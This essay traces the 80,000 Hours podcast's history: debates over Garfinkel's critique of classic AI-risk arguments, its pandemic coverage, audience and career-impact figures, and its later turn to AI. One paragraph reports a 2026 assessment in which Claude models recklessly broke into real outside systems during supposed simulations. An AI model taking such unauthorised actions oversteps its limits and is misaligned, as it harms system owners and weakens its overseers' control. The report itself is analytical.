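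Garfinkel accepted that a machine's intelligence and goals could be independent in principle, but he wanted to know which machines engineers would build. In practice the same training tends to shape both intelligence and goals. If a cleaning robot keeps throwing away its owner's post, its makers will conclude that it is bad at cleaning, rather than good at cleaning but with the wrong goals, and they will keep training it. He also doubted that human preferences were too subtle for a machine to learn, because AI systems already recognised faces and flew helicopters, and nobody could write down exact rules for either. The obvious reply is that an AI could understand what people want without having the goal of providing it.

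He had a similar doubt about power-seeking. Even if most possible goals would lead a capable AI to seek power, engineers do not choose goals at random. Wiblin put a version of this point to Russell, saying that most conceivable designs for a large aeroplane would crash, yet engineers made planes safer as they made them bigger. Russell answered that engineers had known nuclear power was dangerous and had still failed to prevent Chernobyl. He also thought that people often notice a problem and leave it alone, as they had with social media. This is a good reason not to assume that someone will fix AI in time. But most reactors never exploded, so the comparison fits a serious but manageable risk better than near-certain disaster.

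Garfinkel still supported more work on AI safety and governance. He thought deliberately improving the distant future was very hard. Someone living at the start of farming or industrialisation could have done little that would foreseeably make today better. AI at least offered some plausible ways to help, and few people were working on it. AI might make politics less stable or allow bad institutions to become permanent, even if no AI system ever acted against its developers. He also found some newer arguments about AI accidents plausible, but nobody had yet set them out at length.

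Listeners disagreed about how much Garfinkel had weakened the case. One EA Forum commenter replied that the classic arguments were sound as far as they went, but that people had applied them too literally. The newer arguments add premises to the same ideas, so on this view the old ones had got something basic right. Garfinkel's slides had suggested nearly the opposite, that people who had taken years to notice problems with the old arguments should worry about their ability to judge new ones. Another listener had put the chance of AI shooting ahead in under six months at about 50 per cent after reading *Superintelligence*. That estimate had fallen to 10 to 30 per cent before the episode and was 5 to 20 per cent after it.

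On LessWrong, *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI* strongly recommended the interview but responded with 80 minutes of video. It also complained that a podcast suits this kind of criticism less well than a written article. That seems right, because it is hard to check in a 158-minute conversation whether a guest has stated an opponent's premise fairly, and Bostrom was not there to object.

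*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests meant to be simulated. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly, which counts against Garfinkel's hope that AI systems would behave better as they became more capable. But Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in these four cases, so they look more like the milder early problems Garfinkel expected than the deception Bostrom feared.

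### Pandemics before and during COVID-19

Ord ranked engineered pandemics just behind AI, and the show had covered pandemics since its first months. In August 2017, Wiblin interviewed Lempel, who had studied the subject for Open Philanthropy and had not yet joined 80,000 Hours. According to the episode's introduction, the thing most likely to kill more than ten million people in the next 20 years was probably a pandemic. The influenza of 1918 killed about 3 per cent of the world's population, and a disease that deadly would now kill around 200 million people.

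That October, Wiblin spoke to Beth Cameron, who had worked on the Ebola response at the White House and now ran biological programmes at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington. Cameron said that governments panic during an outbreak and neglect the problem once it ends, so officials end up asking for money too late. She also worried that advances in biotechnology would let terrorists bring back smallpox or make something worse. In 2018 the White House merged the pandemic office she had led into another part of its security staff. President Biden restored it in 2021 and put her in charge.

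The warning about ten million deaths came true within five years, at least by one measure. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 caused about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, counting all deaths above the normal number, whether or not the virus was recorded as the cause. Officially reported deaths total only about seven million, but that count misses many people who died without being tested. One pandemic is not enough to show that a probability estimate was right. Many specialists were giving the same warning in 2017, so the show deserves credit more for listening to them than for unusual foresight.

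When the virus appeared, the team dropped its usual reluctance to cover the news. At the start of February 2020, when scientists still called the virus 2019-nCoV, Wiblin and Lempel recorded a bonus episode on how contagious and deadly it seemed to be. They made another in March about what governments and individuals should do. Between those episodes, Cassidy Nelson, a doctor at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave 12 ways to stop the next pandemic. Interviews with the biosecurity researcher Greg Lewis, the public health researcher Tara Kirk Sell and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch followed in April and May.

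Some of this advice held up better than the rest. Nelson wanted governments to fund vaccine methods that scientists could quickly adapt to a new disease. Britain authorised a vaccine of this kind in December 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But the notes to her episode said that travel bans were more often counterproductive. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders and had far fewer deaths than Britain or the United States before vaccines arrived.

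Wiblin later said the show had possibly done too much on pandemics. This is a fairer criticism of the 2020 episodes, which competed with newspaper coverage around the world, than of the interviews with Lempel and Cameron, which came out when few listeners were hearing about the subject anywhere else.

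## How many people listened, and what the show changed

When Wiblin interviewed Lempel and Cameron about pandemics in 2017, the podcast had fewer than 5,000 subscribers. By the end of 2020 it had about 32,000, and people had listened to it for roughly 129,000 hours that year. 80,000 Hours cared more about whether listeners moved into more useful careers than about the size of the audience, but there is much less evidence about those career changes.

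### Counting listeners

The earliest figures come from a 2019 EA Forum comment that Wiblin signed "RW". He counted 87,600 downloads and plays in 2017 and 517,100 in 2018. The podcast gained 4,600 subscribers in its first year and 10,500 in its second. The 2018 download total was almost six times the 2017 total, partly because the show only started in June 2017. The monthly average grew about three and a half times, from about 12,500 to 43,000. New listeners in 2018 also had a back catalogue to work through.

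Wiblin called these download counts massive overestimates of how often anyone heard an episode. They include people who press play and give up after a few seconds, bots, and apps that fetch every new episode for people who never open the app. He expected the exaggeration to stay about the same from year to year, so he thought the figures were still good for comparisons.

Episodes averaged 1.61 hours in 2017 and 1.97 in 2018. If listeners had finished every episode they downloaded, they would have listened for about 141,000 hours in 2017 and 1,019,000 in 2018. The real totals must have been far lower. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours estimated that people listened for 128,881 hours in 2020, when the show had about twice as many subscribers as in 2018. Unless listening fell while subscriptions doubled, the 2018 figure of 1,019,000 hours is at least about eight times too high.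 This comparison is rough because staff changed how they tracked the audience.

| Year | Interviews | Subscribers | Downloads and plays | Hours of listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 15 | 4,000 to 4,600 | 87,600 | – |
| 2018 | 34 | about 15,000 | 517,100 | – |
| 2020 | 24 | 32,369 | – | 128,881 |
| 2021 | 29 | 41,190 | – | 195,902 |
| 2022 | 33 | 60,738 | – | 275,194 |
| 2023 | 31 | 78,445 | – | 306,205 |
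| 2024 | 45 | 99,416 | – | 374,880 |

Wiblin's figures stop at the end of 2018 and the later series begins in 2020, so neither covers 2019.

In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours reported that the average person who started an episode heard more than half of it, even though many episodes lasted two or three hours. Staff hoped that 15,000 subscribers, many of whom had heard tens of hours of detailed material, would produce many more strong applicants for career advice.

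Most likely, a few thousand people listened a great deal in 2020 and most subscribers listened rarely. The episodes released that year ran for about 60.5 hours in total, according to Metaculus' *How long will it take to listen to every episode* (2020), a question on a forecasting site. People listened for 128,881 hours during the year, which is enough for about 2,100 people to hear all of that year's episodes but averages only four hours per subscriber. Wiblin guessed that only a couple of hundred people in the world were extremely keen on the show.

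### How much of the show was about AI

The show had fewer episodes about AI than someone who knew 80,000 Hours' priorities might expect. In the 2021 interview that 80,000 Hours released, Wiblin said that anyone who looked through the episode list might be surprised there were not more on AI.

He was right about the number, as about 14 of the 89 numbered episodes the show released by the end of 2020, or 16 per cent, were mainly about AI. They include the interviews with Brundage, Amodei, Leike, Dafoe, Christiano, Russell and Garfinkel, the one with Olsson and Ziegler, and the one with OpenAI's policy staff. The other five were with Katja Grace on forecasting AI, Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's safety work, Helen Toner on AI and national security, Jeffrey Ding on China, and Danny Hernandez on the falling amount of computation needed to train AI. Adding a few borderline cases, such as Ord's interview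 about *The Precipice*, brings the share to about a fifth.

Episodes on subjects other than AI drew the biggest audiences. During one two-month period in 2018, the most popular episodes were Anders Sandberg on why we see no aliens, Bryan Caplan on the case against education, and Aaron Hamlin on voting reform. A panel of advisers preferred the interview with Dafoe about AI.

This variety may have helped the AI episodes, because people who subscribed for voting reform would also find the interviews with Dafoe and Christiano in their feed. Harris compared each episode to a raffle ticket, with a small chance that a listener would discover a problem they wanted to work on. He also described people who listen for entertainment for a couple of years, notice that their view of the world has changed, and think of AI when they next reconsider their careers. This is plausible, but he was describing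 a type of listener rather than a particular person.

### Career changes

Harris said that many people had changed careers "directly just from listening to the podcast". Wiblin said that a nontrivial number had done so, often after also reading the website or meeting people in effective altruism, though he did not have the figures to hand.

80,000 Hours' own records fit Wiblin's version better. In 2018, its staff found that even their most promising readers almost always needed some personal contact before making a large plan change. According to the charity's 2017 review, people who moved into technical AI safety were typically in their early to mid-twenties, had studied a quantitative subject and already knew about effective altruism. They read the charity's articles on AI safety and then applied for coaching. More than 15 people were by then aiming to do this research at graduate school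 because of 80,000 Hours. Staff mentioned podcasts when explaining how people had moved into work on biological risks, but not when explaining the moves into AI safety.

People who reported a large plan change had first used the website about two years earlier, on average. Most of those who reported one in 2017 had therefore found 80,000 Hours before the podcast existed.

80,000 Hours told three people's stories in its 2018 review, and a podcast episode was not decisive in any of them. Cullen O'Keefe had planned to earn money as a corporate lawyer and give it away, or to work on environmental or prison law. In 2017 an adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions that led to an internship and a job offer at Dafoe's centre in Oxford. Michael Page left a legal career after reading an article about which skills charities lacked, and later advised OpenAI on policy. Cassidy Nelson was working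 as a doctor when she searched online for ways to do more good and found the charity's page on medicine. Advisers then helped her move into biosecurity, and she was a guest on the podcast in 2020, after she had changed careers.

The two students who interviewed Wiblin and Harris in 2021 are better examples of how the podcast influenced listeners. Kearney Capuano was new to effective altruism and got much of her information about it from the show. Aaron Bergman had discovered the movement through GiveWell, which recommends charities, and had since listened to most of the episodes. He credited them with changing how he thought. He found longtermism persuasive but was still passionate about animal welfare. Neither student said that an episode had led them to work on AI.

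The number of new plan changes scored at 10 fell from 50 in 2017 to 38 in 2018, although those scored at 100 rose from two to ten. The total did not rise with the podcast's audience, as it should have if the podcast had been causing many career changes by itself. Staff blamed the disappointing overall results partly on losing a team member for more than six months, which left less time for advice, and they had also become stricter about scoring. The two-year delay would have hidden some of the podcast's effect as well. But in its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours still thought that neither 2018 nor 2019 had produced as many plan changes as 2017. Its leading explanation was that rapid growth from 2015 to 2017 had reached a new audience, and the people who were easiest to persuade had already changed their plans.

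By the end of 2022, 80,000 Hours had tracked 604 plan changes across all its services. It guessed that the true number was nearer 2,000, because many people never report a change. It did not say how many of the changes involved the podcast.

### What the surveys measured

The research group Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, a voluntary questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism. According to 80,000 Hours, 59 per cent of respondents in 2024 said the charity was important for getting them involved, and 34 per cent named it among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact. Those figures cover all of its services. On the second question, the podcast alone was named about as often as the movement's main conferences. Some respondents were probably thinking of episodes released after 2020.

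Organisers find respondents through the movement's own newsletters and websites, so the survey provides little information about listeners who never got involved, and none about anyone the show put off. Respondents could also credit the podcast without having changed jobs. Someone who already planned to work on AI safety might have learned a lot from Christiano's four hours on the subject and named the show for that reason. The result is good evidence that the podcast mattered to people in effective altruism, but much weaker evidence that it drew them into the movement.

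In 2020, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, surveyed people whose careers it thought promising, and about 200 replied. According to 80,000 Hours, it ranked second among the possible influences the survey listed. It also tied for first in respondents' own written answers about what had increased their impact. These rankings give more weight to people whose careers the foundation considered more valuable. That makes sense for a funder deciding where to put its money, but Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours largely agreed about which careers were valuable, so the survey is a poor test of whether their shared priorities were right.

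The rankings cover the website, the advice and the podcast together. A larger survey by the foundation in 2023 asked about the podcast specifically. Of the people who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them, 45 per cent said the podcast was an important part of that influence, though some of them had probably discovered the show after 2020.

The podcast seems to have been better at deepening people's interest than at finding new people. In 2018 the website had 1.6 million unique visitors, about the same as the year before, but the time people spent with 80,000 Hours' material each month rose by 60 per cent, which staff attributed to the podcast. Of the people who first got involved in effective altruism that year, 25 per cent had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours, compared with 9 per cent in 2016. Most of those who came through 80,000 Hours probably found the website first,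 since it had about a hundred visitors for every podcast subscriber.

Staff nevertheless called the podcast one of the best ways to introduce people to effective altruism. Part of their evidence was that people who were already active in the movement, or had already made large plan changes, said they loved it. This does not show that newcomers would keep listening.

Tens of thousands of people had spent many hours hearing how 80,000 Hours approached problems, and Wiblin hoped that some of them could now explain its ideas accurately to others. He thought this might be the show's most important effect, though one that no survey could detect, and he admitted that it was hard to substantiate. Judging by the listening figures, it is less likely among typical subscribers, who heard about four hours in 2020, than among the few thousand who heard far more.

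### Elitism, longtermism and the voice of a movement

Harris thought the most serious criticism of the show was that it was too elitist. Some listeners could not follow the harder episodes, and others felt they had nothing to offer if they could not do AI alignment research. Unlike most documentaries about brilliant scientists, the show ended with practical advice on how to get jobs like the guest's, and Wiblin thought this made the problem worse.

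Harris replied that people can help by taking an interest in these problems and discussing them with friends, and that the range of topics gave most listeners something they could work on. Wiblin pointed out that a 25-year-old listener should not expect to match a guest with 35 years of experience. He also said that the show advertised broadly, and that most of 80,000 Hours' staff had not attended universities as prestigious as the Ivy League. But in 2018 the staff wanted to attract more of what they called tier 1 applicants for advice, such as computer scientists from one of the world's top 20 universities, and they thought the podcast was at the right level for them. A show made for those people will discourage some other listeners, even if its hosts speak kindly about them.

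Wiblin expected the most common complaint to be that most episodes took a longtermist view. He estimated that global development received about half of the money given by people in effective altruism but was the subject of only about 10 per cent of episodes. He answered that the staff believed longtermism was broadly true, so hiding this would betray their views about how people could do the most good. He accepted that if they were wrong, they were wasting a lot of their influence. This is a reasonable defence for a show that is open about its outlook. The team added several episodes on global health and development in 2021.

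Wiblin did not want listeners to take the show as speaking for effective altruism as a whole, and he said the team had deliberately never renamed it "The Effective Altruism Podcast". He doubted that disclaimers would make much difference and hoped that other groups would publish more. In 2021, the team released ten old episodes as a separate feed called *Effective Altruism: An Introduction*. People complained that none of them was about global development or animal welfare, two of the movement's most popular causes. The team planned a second feed covering ten global problems. Harris explained that a feed with effective altruism in its name attracted many listeners, so avoiding the label would waste an opportunity. But newcomers are likely to think that an introduction with that name presents what the movement believes.

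### The show after 2020

80,000 Hours (2023) reported that people listened to the podcast for twice as long in 2022 as in 2020. The team began prioritising video in late 2024, and by June 2025 YouTube accounted for 64 per cent of the time people spent with the show, up from 20 per cent in 2024. Based on the year so far, staff projected a total of 560,000 hours for 2025, more than four times the 2020 figure. Later in 2025 the show had about 127,000 subscribers across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts. Staff suspected that YouTube viewers were less engaged than listeners elsewhere, so the show's influence may not have grown as fast as its audience.

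The show's subject also narrowed. In 2021 Harris said that he and Wiblin did not want to find one day that 80 per cent of the past year's episodes had been about AI. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping the world handle the arrival of AGI, and later that year the podcast team expected about 80 per cent of new episodes to be about AI. 80,000 Hours' job advertisement *Open positions to grow our podcast team* gave the show's aim as helping the world reach a flourishing future with AGI.

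The team had changed its mind about how soon powerful AI might arrive, so it adopted the approach Harris had called a mistake. Some long-time listeners objected. One had recommended the podcast to dozens of people when it covered a wide range of subjects, but to nobody since. Another doubted that anyone who was not already interested in AI would start listening, which would mean losing people who came to hear about voting reform and then went on to listen to Dafoe. Wiblin replied that he too had begun to worry that the show was narrow and repetitive, but that current circumstances required a different strategy. By June 2026 he had two co-hosts, Luisa Rodriguez and Zershaaneh Qureshi, and My Podcast Data listed the podcast's feed as offering "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence".
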